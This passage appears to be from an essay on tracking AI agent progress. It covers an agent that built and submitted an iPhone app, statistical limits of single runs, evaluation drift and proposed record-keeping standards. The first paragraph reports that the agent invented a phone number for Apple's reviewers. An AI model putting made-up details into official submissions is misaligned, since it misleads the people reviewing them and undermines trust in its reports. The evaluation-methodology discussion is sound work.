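In the first one, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, posted a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of a failure by the agent, which had lost track of where its login details were. According to the logs, the agent also invented a phone number for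 Apple's reviewers.

This is good evidence that an agent could publish an app in 2026 with very little help, but weak evidence of how often it would succeed, because a single success is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. A change between two single runs is even weaker evidence that the success rate changed. An agent with a true success rate of 50% in both years would fail the first time and succeed the second time in a quarter of cases.

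Kapoor and colleagues warn that the same evaluation a year later is "no longer comparable", because the information available to an agent grows. They also released the full logs of their test, so a later agent may find a detailed record of how an earlier one succeeded. Other changes could make the task harder. For example, Apple could introduce stricter checks, because the researchers told it about their results four weeks before publication and urged app stores to prepare for large numbers of submissions by agents.

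Evaluators could measure change by storing the first agent and running it again beside a new one. Development and submission cost $25 of the roughly $1,000 total, and the agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had finished its review. Ten runs of each agent, stopped before submission, would therefore cost about $500 plus setup and would not burden Apple's reviewers. However, these runs would leave out the review, which is the part of the task that Apple can change most.

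### What a series should publish

Readers cannot correct a trend if its publishers release only the scores. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, propose a standard bundle of records for agent evaluations. It contains the following:

- the task, the agent's actions, the replies from its environment, the files it produced, the timing and any failures
- the rule that turned those records into a score
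- a list of what the score leaves out

Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. This omission can hide downward drift. Suppose an agent passes 100 of 200 tasks in the first year, or 50%. In the second year, 20 tasks crash because their websites have closed, including 10 that the agent had passed. The other results stay the same. If the software drops crashed runs, the score is 90 out of 180, which is still 50%. If it counts them as failures, the score falls to 45%.

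Stored records also let evaluators grade both years' outputs in the same way. Masters and colleagues regraded existing outputs under different rules and found differences of up to 20.9 percentage points. On MLE-bench, the same competition entries had a pass rate of 34.2% if they had to beat the median human entry and 13.3% if they needed a gold medal. On BrowseComp, four graders' scores for the same answers spanned 4.2 points, enough to hide a year's drift or be mistaken for it.

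Harbor, a platform for running agent evaluations, lets each task file specify full internet access, no access, or a list of allowed sites. Harbor's *Network Policy* gives separate settings for the agent and the grader, so an evaluator can let the agent search while keeping the grader offline. A saved copy of the task file records these access rules but not what the allowed sites contained.

A series meant to track progress should publish at least these records for every result.

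| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates of the runs, and the date of any snapshot | Separates the web date from the release date |
| Search provider, version and settings | Helps to identify a change in search results |
| Blocked and allowed sites | Shows which leaks and legitimate sources the agent could reach |
| Package versions, and identifiers for downloaded models and datasets | Reveals whether a later agent had better tools |
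| Scaffold version, prompts, and limits on time and tokens | Allows an exact rerun |
| Anchor models' scores at each date, with the number of runs | Gives an estimate of drift and its uncertainty |
| Failed, crashed and discarded runs | Exposes closed sites and changes in how the software handles errors |
| Grader version and scoring rule | Lets others grade old and new runs in the same way |
| Full logs, including the text of pages and tool replies | Allows checks for leaks and changed pages |

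Rollout cards allow extra fields, where evaluators can store the web date and search settings. Publishing full logs can conflict with keeping tasks private, as METR does with most of its tasks. The standard lets evaluators redact a log or restrict access to it, provided the card states what they withheld and why.
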